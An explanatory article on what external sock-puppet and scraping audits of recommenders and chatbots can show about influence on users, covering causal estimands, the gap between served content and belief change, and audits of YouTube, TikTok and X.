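# What external sock-puppet audits can and cannot show about AI influence on real users

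## What sock-puppet audits measure and what a claim of influence needs

A recommender is software that picks the few posts, videos, articles or products each person sees from a collection too large to browse. YouTube's suggested videos and the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X come from recommenders. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes replies to what people type. Both personalise their output, meaning it depends on who the user is or what they did before. Two people who open the same app or ask the same question may get different things, and neither can see what the other got.

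Outside researchers usually have only black-box access to these systems, which means they can see the inputs and outputs but not the code, the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the logs. Many therefore pose as users. They open accounts, give each one a set of habits, and record what the platform offers it. Such an account is called a sock puppet, whether a script or an AI model runs it.

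Public debate, though, is mostly about what people come to think. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a newspaper op-ed that called YouTube potentially "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". That is a causal claim about people's beliefs. Connecting it to a record of what sock puppets received takes several further steps, most of which need another kind of evidence.

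### Five audit designs

The audit method grew out of tests for discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised audits to detect racial bias among landlords. Later, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha". They assigned the names at random, so a systematic gap in replies had to come from the name. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to online platforms and described five audit designs.

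In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would achieve much, partly because companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets and partly because a ranking rule's effects depend on the data it runs on. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did.

In a noninvasive user audit, real users answer questions about what they saw or share their records. This leaves the platform undisturbed. But the auditor assigns nothing at random, so if poorer users get worse search results, the cause could be their income, location, past searches or something else. Users' memories are also unreliable, although software that captures the screen avoids this problem.

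A scraping audit sends automated queries to a system and records the answers, without building up a user history. One journalist requested Netflix web addresses in sequence until he had counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. No subscriber browses this way, but that doesn't affect a count of genres.

In a sock-puppet audit, programs impersonate users, and the researchers decide at random which trait each account displays. This is the closest relative of the CV experiment. It also reaches traits that people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as HIV status or poverty. A crowdsourced audit keeps the same design and replaces the programs with hired people or volunteers. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, largely because US anti-hacking law seemed to threaten automated accounts and not human ones. The humans in it are still testers, however. They may be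 searching for what the researchers told them to search for, and in that case their records do not show what they would have done on a free evening. (A later list for regulators, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds a sixth method, the audit through an API, the connection that a company provides for programmers.)

Whether an audit can show cause depends more on whether the researchers control the inputs than on which of these names it goes by. Sandvig and colleagues described scraping as a design without randomisation, but researchers have since added randomisation to it. For *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), researchers gave a language model a fixed list of invented hotels, randomly assigned reputation signals to them, and recorded which hotel the model chose. A difference in its choices is then an effect of the signals. By contrast, *The Wisdom of the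 Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, reports only associations, because the researchers could not move a comment up the page or reword it on a live site while holding everything else constant.

So an external audit can support a strong causal claim about a system's output, or sometimes about one stage of producing it. The hotel audit tested the final choice from a given list and deliberately left out the search that compiles the list, although the recommendation a real traveller receives depends on both.

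### From system to belief

Influence on belief runs along a chain:

system → served content → consumption → belief

Served content is what the system offers an account, whether or not anyone reads it. Consumption is what a person actually watches, reads or discusses. The chain can break at any arrow. A video can sit in a sidebar and get no clicks, and a viewer can watch one to the end and think it nonsense. (With a chatbot the served content is a reply that the user asked for, so the step from serving to reading is probably shorter.)

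*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of personalised news, warns that even a platform's own logs do not capture everything a reader was exposed to, and that clicks are an incomplete sign of attention. Sock-puppet audits measure only the content served, which comes before exposure and attention. The Reddit audit found that the search tool reduced first-person testimony and gave some perspectives less exposure, and states that it did not measure whether this changed users' trust, understanding, sense of consensus or decisions.

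It helps to write down the two quantities at issue. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that a causal audit measure is undefined until the auditor has stated an intervention, an outcome, and a rule that turns the outcome into a number. For a sock-puppet audit that compares two feeds, let a₁ be the recommender as it runs and a₀ a stated alternative, such as a feed in order of time. Let C be the share of served items with some political slant. And let π be the behaviour policy, the rule that decides how the account acts on each item, which may be as crude as "play the top suggestion to the end". The audit estimates

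D(π) = E[C | a₁, π] − E[C | a₀, π]

where E stands for the average over accounts that follow π. (Other audits keep the system fixed and vary the account, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did with displayed age, gender and location on X.)

A claim of influence concerns a different quantity:

T = E[Bᵢ(a₁) − Bᵢ(a₀)]

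Here i is a real person from a stated population, and Bᵢ(a₁) is the attitude that person would hold on a stated date after using the recommender. Bᵢ(a₀) is the attitude the same person would hold on that date after using the alternative. The notation follows the potential-outcomes framework, which *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) sets out for political scientists. Nobody can observe both attitudes, because each person experiences only one of the two histories. If people are randomly assigned to the two systems, the difference between the groups' average attitudes is an unbiased estimate of T.

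T is undefined until the alternative, a₀, is specified. A chronological feed, a gentler ranking and no social media at all are possible choices, and each gives a different value of T. Many audits include no such alternative. Comparing what left-leaning and right-leaning sock puppets receive from the same feed shows how the feed sorts its users. It does not show what either group would have seen without the feed, so it cannot establish even the exposure half of a claim about influence.

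### Five conditions for getting from D to T

Suppose an audit has a sensible a₀ and a solid estimate of D(π). To reach T, researchers need to know five more things.

The synthetic accounts must resemble real users closely enough that the platform treats them alike. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, describe the usual procedure. Auditors play a training set of videos to each account so that the platform can infer its tastes, start it on a seed video, follow the suggestions from there, and compare the resulting trees of recommendations. This gives each account only a thin history. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics from one location during ten days of main data collection, with a single interest per account. The paper notes that real adolescents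 have several overlapping interests, and that a new account may not be shown the same content as a long-established one.

A claim of influence also requires that people take up what the system serves. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) addresses two findings that seem to conflict. Automated audits that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material, while records of real users suggested that recommenders were not the main route to it. In the paper's simulation, users attach different values to different items. Blindly following recommendations still leads to niche content, but users who choose by value rarely pick it, and the recommender may then offer it less. The simulation shows only that the two findings are compatible, but it also raises a problem for auditors, because what users choose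 affects what they are served next. An audit account that clicks on everything may therefore receive a feed that few people's own choices would produce.

Served content changes a person's media diet only if it displaces something different. Someone who would have found the same commentator through a subscription or a link on another site ends up with the same diet either way. Budak and colleagues, reviewing research on false and extreme content, conclude that user demand explains more of its consumption than algorithms do, and that recommenders offer extreme content mainly to people who have already sought it out. If they are right, a large part of D could leave people's diets unchanged for the content that worries people most.

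Only studies of people can measure how beliefs respond to the changed information diet, because sock puppets have no beliefs to change. The response may be zero, or it may be negative if people who see more of a view they dislike become more opposed to it.

Finally, an audit may run for days, while the claim is usually about months or years. Budak and colleagues note that effects on attitudes tend to decay quickly, so harm is less likely to build up in a typical user than in someone with frequent and intense exposure. But recommenders can also prolong an effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform changed how users engaged, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the change in engagement outlasted the campaign. What a recommender learns from one user can also affect others. In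 the causal graph that Sharma and colleagues draw, what one user receives depends on the histories of all the others. The notation for T leaves this out because it treats each person's outcome as depending only on that person's own system. An experiment that switches 1% of users to a new ranking may therefore miss part of what would happen if everyone switched.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is made up. An audit finds that a recommender raises the slanted share of the items it recommends by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 50%. Real users get 30% of their views from recommendations and the rest from searches, subscriptions and links. If they pick from the recommendations in the proportions served, the slanted share of all their viewing rises by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. Half of those extra slanted views replace views that were equally slanted, so the net change is 3 points.

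Suppose an experiment has shown that going from no slanted content to only slanted content moves an attitude by 0.2 standard deviations (sd, a measure of how much people's attitudes vary), and that smaller changes in the share of slanted content have proportionally smaller effects. The recommender's average effect is then 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 sd, or 0.15 points on a 100-point attitude scale with an sd of 25 points. An experiment with two equal groups would need roughly 436,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level.

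The audit measured only D, the 20-point difference. If users took 70% of their views from recommendations and none of the extra slanted views replaced other slanted views, the same audit result would imply an effect of 0.028 sd, nearly five times the previous estimate. If every extra slanted view replaced another, the effect would be zero. A large D is compatible with all of these effects, so knowing whether it is 18 or 22 points would tell us very little about which is right.

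### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The arithmetic above multiplies an average change in diet by an average response, as though everyone had that same change and that same response. Better measurements of the same averages would not fix this flaw.

Suppose instead that the 3 points come entirely from 3% of users, who go from watching no slanted content to watching nothing else, while the other 97% see no change. Suppose too that these users are unusually impressionable and respond by a full 1 sd. The average effect is now 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 sd, five times the earlier figure, and all of it falls on that group. Both the average change in exposure and the average response to a complete change in viewing can be the same as before. The average response is still 0.2 sd if the other 97% would respond by about 0.175 sd to such a change.

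In general, with xᵢ for the change in person i's diet and rᵢ for that person's response to a complete change,

mean(xᵢ × rᵢ) = mean(xᵢ) × mean(rᵢ) + covariance(xᵢ, rᵢ)

The covariance measures how far the people whose diets change most also respond most. Here it is 0.024, four times the product of the averages. An audit does not measure it. An experiment that assigns diets at random and estimates only the average response does not measure it either, because random assignment replaces the diets the feed would have given people with diets unrelated to their susceptibility.

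The covariance can even reverse the sign. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which a treatment raises an intermediate variable by 0.2 on average, and the intermediate variable raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the effect that passes through it is −0.2. Suppose the treatment is a feed and the intermediate variable is exposure to slanted content. For 30% of people, the feed causes exposure, and the content moves their attitudes away from the slant. For another 10%, the feed prevents exposure to content that would have had the same effect, so their attitudes move towards the slant. The remaining 60% would find the content persuasive, but the feed makes no difference to whether they see it. Perfect randomised experiments would find a positive average effect for each link, and anyone who multiplied the two would get the direction wrong. *The Product and Difference Fallacies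 for Indirect Effects* (Glynn, 2012) shows that multiplying can also produce a false null, even when the estimate for each link is unbiased.

A direct experiment on T avoids the multiplication, but its average can hide the same pattern. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots four populations with the same average effect of 0.1. In one, the effect is 0.1 for everyone, while in another it is zero for most people and large for a few. A regulator would need different studies for these two cases. In the invented example, researchers who could identify the susceptible 3% beforehand and randomise only among them would need fewer than 20 people in each group to detect an effect of 1 sd.

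Real exposure is at least as uneven as exposure in the invented example. Budak and colleagues report that 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. These figures show who sees such content, but not how much of it a recommender added. They also don't show whether the covariance is positive or negative. The heaviest viewers may be the easiest to influence, or they may have arrived already convinced, with little room to change further.

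## Sock-puppet and scraping audits of recommenders

In a sock-puppet audit of a recommender, auditors create accounts, train them, collect what the platform recommends, classify that content, and compare groups of accounts.

When auditors create an account, they set the information the platform starts with, such as a birth date, a display name and an apparent location. They usually train the account by playing videos on it, though some puppets follow chosen accounts instead, as in an audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024). The puppet then opens its home page or feed and records what appears, while its behaviour policy continues to shape the feed.

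A large audit gathers too much content for anyone to watch, so auditors classify it by proxy. They have labelled videos using the channel that posted them, the politics of the people who shared them, or a language model's reading of the transcripts. They then compare accounts with different histories, accounts with different displayed traits, or two feeds on the same account.

### Identical twins and noise

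Two identical accounts that open TikTok at the same moment get different videos, because the recommender mixes in some variety and chance. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) measured this difference by running pairs of matching accounts side by side in the summer of 2021. In 11 control set-ups, both accounts only scrolled, and between 66% and 70% of the posts differed within these pairs. If an auditor gave one account a left-wing history and the other a right-wing one, a 70% difference between their posts would therefore not show that the histories had any effect.

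Chance always raises the share of posts that differ between two accounts, because that share can't fall below zero, and running more pairs doesn't fix this. The auditor has to subtract the difference between identical, untreated accounts from the difference between treated ones. A signed measure, such as the right-leaning share of one group's feed minus that of another's, is easier to use because chance pushes it in both directions and averages out over many accounts. The auditor can then use identical accounts to find out how many are enough.

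Boeker and Urman tested one action at a time, using the idle twins as their baseline. Following a creator changed the feed most. Watching some videos for longer had the next largest effect, slightly larger than liking them. In every set-up, the difference between the twins' feeds dropped around the end of each week, which they put down to software updates. If they had run one twin on a Thursday and the other on a Sunday, they could have mistaken the effect of an update for personalisation.

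### YouTube in 2019

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, one of the best-known audits, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) examined whether the site led viewers from mild to extreme channels. They sorted 349 channels into four groups. Three were political: the Intellectual Dark Web (academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ), the Alt-lite (activists who flirt with white-nationalist ideas but disown white supremacy) and the Alt-right (open advocates of ideas such as a white ethnostate). The fourth, ordinary media channels, served as a comparison. They used no accounts, and none of the more than 2 million recommendations they scraped between May and July 2019 were personalised.

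They used these to build a map in which each channel was a point and each link was weighted by how often YouTube recommended one channel from the other. A simulated viewer started at a channel, with popular channels more likely to be chosen, and followed five links, each picked at random in proportion to its weight. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each starting group.

YouTube then recommended related channels as well as videos. About 4% of simulated walks that began in the Alt-lite and followed channel recommendations reached an Alt-right channel within five steps, as did 1.5% of those that began in the Intellectual Dark Web. The figure for walks that began in the Alt-lite and followed video recommendations was about 0.05%. Even that is probably too high for a viewer who follows suggestions at random, because the simulation excluded the more than 75% of video recommendations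 that led to channels outside the study.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that their data did not allow "bold claims" about whether recommendations steer users towards extremes. Their stronger conclusion, that users were radicalising, came from a separate analysis of 72 million comments by real people. Many who had once commented only on the milder channels later commented on Alt-right ones. The study found that recommendations could lead from one to the other, but it had no evidence that these users had followed them. They could have found the Alt-right channels through a link on another site or a guest appearance on a podcast.

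### YouTube by early 2022

A scraper with no watch history cannot show what YouTube recommends to someone who has watched partisan videos for months. To address this, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 trained puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Their preprint dates from March 2022, so the audit describes YouTube as it was then or earlier.

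Each puppet was a separate browser, not signed in to an account, with one of five political positions from very left to very right. It watched 100 videos from that position for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded its home page, started a randomly chosen political video, and had the puppet follow the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. To place a video politically, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those users followed:

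slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A score of −1 means the sharers followed only left-wing figures, and +1 means they followed only right-wing ones. The score describes a video's audience, so a neutral report shared mostly by conservatives would count as right-wing.

The home page clearly reflected the training. The top suggestion was very left for 58.0% of very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. But about 16% of the top suggestions to very-left puppets were right or very right, and about 8% of those to very-right puppets were left or very left.

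The evidence for a gradual descent into extremism was much weaker. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos rose to 1.7 times its starting level at the first recommendation step and was about 1.3 times that level at the twentieth. Since the starting videos came from all five positions, this looks like YouTube quickly returning to videos that match the puppet's watch history. Very-left puppets had no comparable rise. The average slant of the very-right videos shown to very-right puppets went from +0.77 to +0.79 over the course of the recommendations, and that of the very-left videos shown to very-left puppets went from −0.75 to −0.79.

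The preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), gives somewhat larger shifts, from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left and from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right, and concludes that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published paper reports no meaningful increase in extremity. Both versions count the same 15,323,930 videos, so their conclusions differ because of how the researchers scored and described them.

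The published paper reports that the share of suggestions from channels on existing lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic sources rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and that 36.1% of puppets received at least one such suggestion. These figures are consistent, because 20 independent draws with a 2.2% chance each give a 36% chance of at least one hit. The lists are broad, covering the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement.

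The 36.1% that the abstract describes as "users" were sock puppets that always played the next suggestion. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they had no data on what real users click and could not measure attitudes.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

A record of served videos is a better guide to what people at least glimpse on TikTok than on YouTube, because TikTok plays the next video and viewers can only swipe it away, while YouTube viewers usually choose it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) audited TikTok from 30 April to 11 November 2024 in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*.

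Every week the researchers created 21 accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, nine watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos and nine watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones. Three neutral accounts in Georgia skipped this training. All 21 then watched the "For You" feed for six days. The researchers kept 323 of the 567 runs. They lost some to internet failures and TikTok's removal of bots, and discarded others to compare Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week over the same number of videos. Three language models classified the transcripts by majority vote, but only 22.8% of the distinct recommended videos had transcripts.

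Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican-trained accounts did. Most of the asymmetry came from videos attacking a party rather than praising one.

Whether this amounts to bias depends on what TikTok should have served. An even split between the parties is one standard, but Republican videos might have been more popular. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore simulated 48 alternative feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, shares, follower counts and similar measures. The real feed leaned Republican by about 20 percentage points, more than any simulated feed, and most of those leaned Democratic.

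This rules out the simplest explanations based on popularity, but not one based on watch time, which outsiders cannot see and which Boeker and Urman had found to influence the feed. If Democrats tended to keep watching videos that attacked their own party, a recommender built with no political aim could learn to show them more of those videos. The researchers found no sign of this in the comments, but the differences they compared were not statistically significant, and commenters are a small part of the audience. The audit gives good evidence that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently, but much weaker evidence about why.

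### X after the 2024 election

The puppets in these audits watched whatever came next. Morosini and colleagues instead gave an AI model, GPT-4o, each post along with the account's persona, and had it choose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and political outlook, based on census data and a Pew Research Center typology of American voters.

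The design called for 80 accounts per persona, 1,120 in total. Many failed X's verification, and 826 went into operation between 5 and 28 November 2024, starting on election day. They recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. Each account split its sessions equally between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Because each account used both feeds, the researchers could calculate amplification, or how much more often a kind of content appears in the algorithmic feed than in the comparison feed. If r is the average share of posts of that kind, then

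amplification = (r in For You / r in Following − 1) × 100%

A post counted as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5, and as polarising if it set social groups against each other in moral terms. The last column below applies the amplification to the share in the Following feed.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification (95% interval) | Implied share of For You feed |
|---|---|---|---|
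| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4% to +69.7%) | 5.4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7% to +41.6%) | 18.5% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8% to +31.9%) | 18.4% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1% to +19.8%) | 43.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6% to +2.1%) | 6.1% |

The percentages are relative, so the largest one does not correspond to the largest absolute increase. Toxic posts rose by about 1.5 per 100 posts, and political posts by more than 5.

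These figures are a real instance of D(π), with the Following feed as the stated alternative. That feed is not neutral. The accounts initially chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, and the feed contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, although eight of the 14 personas leaned left. Amplification excludes any slant that the two feeds share. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison measures the full difference between the feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

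The effects also differed widely between left-leaning and right-leaning personas, which can't be seen in the averages. Toxic content rose by 80.3% for left-leaning personas and showed no significant change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning content rose by a similar amount for both groups (22.3% and 24.5%), while left-leaning content fell by 17.0% for right-leaning personas and barely changed for left-leaning ones. These comparisons rest on only eight personas in one group and six in the other, so they are less secure than one would expect from the number of posts.

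The AI's habits may have contributed. The agents opened the replies to 57.1% of posts, liked 5.8%, and followed an author only 13 times in more than 243,000 decisions. Probably few people use X this way. If X treats opening the replies as a sign of interest, and if agents with left-leaning personas often opened the replies to posts those personas would find appalling, X would have shown them more such posts. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's way of engaging may have affected how much amplification they found, though they say the comparison between feeds is valid for these accounts.

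The results also depended on the length of the audit. On the accounts' first day, left-leaning content was 21.7% rarer in the For You feed than in the Following feed, a statistically significant gap. After a week, the gap was 6.2% and no longer significant. Auditors who stopped after one day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts.

### Separating who a user is from what a user does

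If real 55-year-olds receive more toxic posts than real 25-year-olds, X may be using their age to choose posts, or older people may click on different things. Audits that give each type of user its own script are no better than audits of volunteers at separating these explanations.

Morosini and colleagues separated them by dividing each persona's accounts into four groups. One group displayed the persona's own details. In each of the others they changed one signal: the birth date, the apparent location, or the gender suggested by the display name. The instructions to the AI stayed the same, so an account could display an age of 55 while the model behind it still reacted as a 25-year-old. For a signal S with values s₁ and s₀, and an outcome Y such as the toxic share of the feed, they define the policy-conditional signal response as

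Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

The behaviour policy π is the same in both terms. A comparison of real older and younger users changes the policy as well, from π₀ to π₁, and it splits into two parts:

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] = Δπ₁(s₁, s₀) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first part is X's response to the displayed age, and the second is its response to behaviour. Someone investigating age discrimination wants the first part, but finding out what older people actually receive requires the sum, and therefore knowing how older people behave.

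Accounts run with the same policy can still take different actions. If X initially sends the "older" account different posts, the model will react to those posts, and X will respond in turn. Δπ includes all of these later effects.

For the demographic tests, the researchers used the difference between the two feeds in percentage points. Averaged over all personas, the demographic signals had little effect. Two of the 18 estimated effects reached the usual 5% significance level. Displaying an older age increased the extra toxic content by 0.80 points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising content by 1.60 points. Neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Displayed gender had no significant average effect on any outcome.

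Within individual personas there were more signs of a response. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, when about 13 would be by chance. For each of the six outcomes, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The effects ran in opposite directions in different personas, which would explain why they disappeared in the average. Morosini and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because each group had at most 20 accounts, and they warn against relying on any single effect. The finding matters mainly as a warning to other auditors, since an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular kind of user.

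The null results are ambiguous in another way. X receives a birth date when someone registers, but it would have to infer gender from the name. If it didn't, changing the name would have no effect even on a system that treats men and women differently.

Morosini and colleagues list three main limits. All the accounts were new, and X may give more weight to profile details when an account has little history. The study covered the weeks after a presidential election, when the site was full of political posts. And GPT-4o may react to posts differently from the people it imitates. They point out that a bias in the model that adds the same amount to every group cancels out when they compare groups within a persona. A bias that changes how strongly X responds to a signal would not cancel, for example if constant engagement gives X so much data about an account that it stops using the birth date.

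### What an audit of served content can establish

An audit can establish that a system serves certain content to an account that behaves in a given way. If a platform has promised not to recommend self-harm videos to children, a few test accounts that receive them are enough to show that it has broken the promise. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding such cases. The program learns by trial and error which actions bring a TikTok feed closer to a chosen topic and mood, and it got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. This shows that an account can steer its feed toward such content, but not how many real users do.

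An audit can also establish that a system treats matched accounts differently. With random assignment and enough copies, this finding is causal, as in the CV experiments. It doesn't establish the owner's motives, so a regulator who wants to know whether TikTok intended to favour a party would need internal documents.

Auditors can show that a system's output has changed by repeating the same procedure, but this does not show that the algorithm caused the change. In the TikTok audit, both Democratic and Republican accounts received more content from their own side as the election approached. The accounts were new each week, so their age cannot explain the increase. TikTok may have changed its recommender, or campaigns and their supporters may have posted more partisan videos. Recording a chronological feed on the same days would help distinguish these explanations, because an increase in partisan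 posts would appear there too.

All three claims are tied to a date, and later attempts to repeat some audits have failed to reproduce their findings.

How common an experience is among real users does not follow from any of them. Prevalence is a weighted average,

prevalence = Σ w(π) × E[Y | π]

where w(π) is the share of users who behave according to π and the sum runs over all the ways people behave. An audit estimates E[Y | π] for the few policies it tried and tells us nothing about w. Reweighting the puppets to match the population helps only if they cover the behaviour that matters. In Haroon and colleagues' audit, 32% of left and centre puppets and 40% of very-right ones met a problematic channel. Any mixture of the five groups would give a figure between those two, which makes the result look robust. But every puppet in every group played 20 suggestions in a row. The figure for people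 who watch two videos and leave could be far below 32%, and no reweighting of these puppets would reveal it. Nor do the puppets show what people would have watched without the recommender, a gap that Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, set out to fill with bots that start from real users' histories.

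Sock-puppet audits cannot measure belief change, and more lifelike puppets would not fix this. GPT-4o judged each post on X separately, with no memory of earlier posts and from a fixed persona. This kept the comparisons clean, but it also meant that nothing an account read could change its opinions or its reaction to the next post. A person persuaded by the feed would start to click on different things, and the feed would adapt in response. Measuring that requires an experiment on real people, such as the randomised one on X.

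## Simulations and repeat studies that test the audit method

Two audits of the same platform may disagree because the platform changed between them or because the auditors set up their accounts differently. Some audits of YouTube found that its recommendations lead towards niche and extreme videos, while others found that they lead back to popular ones. Chandio and colleagues suspected that differences in method explained part of this disagreement, so they ran sets of YouTube audits that differed in one setting at a time.

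### Which settings matter on YouTube

Each puppet first watched 32 training videos on fringe topics such as the flat Earth, from either a niche set or a mainstream set. The niche videos came from online forums that promote these ideas and averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream videos were popular ones on the same topics and averaged 5.9 million views. The puppet then opened a seed video, either a fringe video about illegal immigration with 7,100 views or a popular one about the actor Will Smith's slap at the Oscars with 3.8 million views. From there, puppets followed five paths through the suggestions for ten steps, recording at least 40 suggestions at each step.

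The researchers ran the puppets in step, seconds apart. They measured the gap in average views between puppets with different settings, then subtracted the gap between puppets with the same settings to allow for chance. The table gives the remaining difference.

| Setting changed | Effect on average views, in millions (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Step 1 or step 10 of the path | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) |
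| Seed video, after niche training | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
| Watch history kept or cleared | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) |
| Training set, with the niche seed | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
| Seed video, after mainstream training | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Training set, with the mainstream seed | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| Logged in, or known only by a browser cookie | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Clicking suggestions, or loading their addresses | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) |
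| Watching 50% or 25% of each video | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) |

Depth had the largest effect. The suggestions averaged 13.7 million views right after the seed video and 6.0 million at the tenth step. The variety of channels also fell, from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about 9. An auditor who stopped after one step would describe a site that promotes popular videos from many sources, but after ten steps would describe one that narrows what people see.

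On average, changing the single seed video had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. If auditors train a puppet to look like a long-standing viewer of fringe content and then start it on a popular video, they may therefore undo much of the training's effect.

Logging in, clicking and watch time made no significant difference, and Chandio and colleagues advise auditors to save money on all three. The evidence on watch time is weak. Two batches of puppets that both watched half of each video averaged 7.8 million and 12.1 million views, a difference larger than most of the effects in the table. With that much noise and only four recommendation trees per batch, the study could have missed an effect as large as that of changing the seed.

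The study also explains less of the disagreement between audits than it suggests. Chandio and colleagues point to two audits that reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political lean. The audits used different seed videos, watch times and ways of maintaining account state, and the paper says each of these can have a significant influence. In the paper's own tests, the seed videos had a significant influence but watch time did not, and account state mattered only when the watch history was cleared. The tests measured popularity, variety and topic, so they can't show how much a different seed would change a measure of political slant.

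### A simulated Twitter

On a live site, outsiders can see that two methods give different answers but not which answer is closer to the truth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by building their own platform. They trained models to predict a user's likes and retweets, using data from volunteers whose browser extension had recorded 16.7 million tweet views and whether the volunteers liked or retweeted what they saw. They then took 6,363 real French Twitter accounts, collected tweets from the people those accounts followed, and generated two feeds for each account over 15 days. One feed ranked tweets by how likely they were to get a reaction, and the other showed the newest first.

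The researchers had written the ranking themselves, so they could calculate the real difference between the feeds for users with realistic habits and compare it with what an audit would find. One measure was the age of the tweets.

| Simulated accounts | Median age, newest-first feed | Median age, engagement feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
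| Follow a realistic number | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Read 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Read 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

Puppets that follow few accounts would find only about half of the real gap. They receive few new tweets, so even the newest-first feed soon reaches tweets that are several hours old, and the engagement ranking has few tweets to choose from. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's figures and discussion support the finding as given here. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, and a third follow more than 1,000. The puppets in one earlier audit followed between 55 and 59.

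Short sessions have the opposite effect. Both feeds draw on the same pool of tweets, so they differ most at the top and grow more alike as the user scrolls. An audit of the top ten tweets would find that the engagement feed reduces the effective number of authors by 40.0%, compared with 29.8% for sessions of realistic length (the median real session was 30 tweets). An audit with too few follows and too short a session could therefore come close to the right answer by luck, and its results would not show that two errors had offset each other.

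The same feed can appear to suppress or amplify a party's tweets, depending on whether an auditor counts the people who saw them or the times they appeared. The engagement feed showed at least one tweet from politicians of the far-left party LFI to 9.7% fewer far-left users than the newest-first feed did. But those politicians' tweets appeared 34.4% more often in far-left users' feeds, because the users who did see them saw them more often.

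Averages over all users were misleading in a similar way. Overall, the engagement feed favoured right-wing politicians over left-wing ones, as Twitter's own researchers had found on the real site. Within each political group, it mostly favoured politicians the group already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 30.8% fewer from centrists. The ranking contained no rule favouring the right, so an overall lean like this can arise without one.

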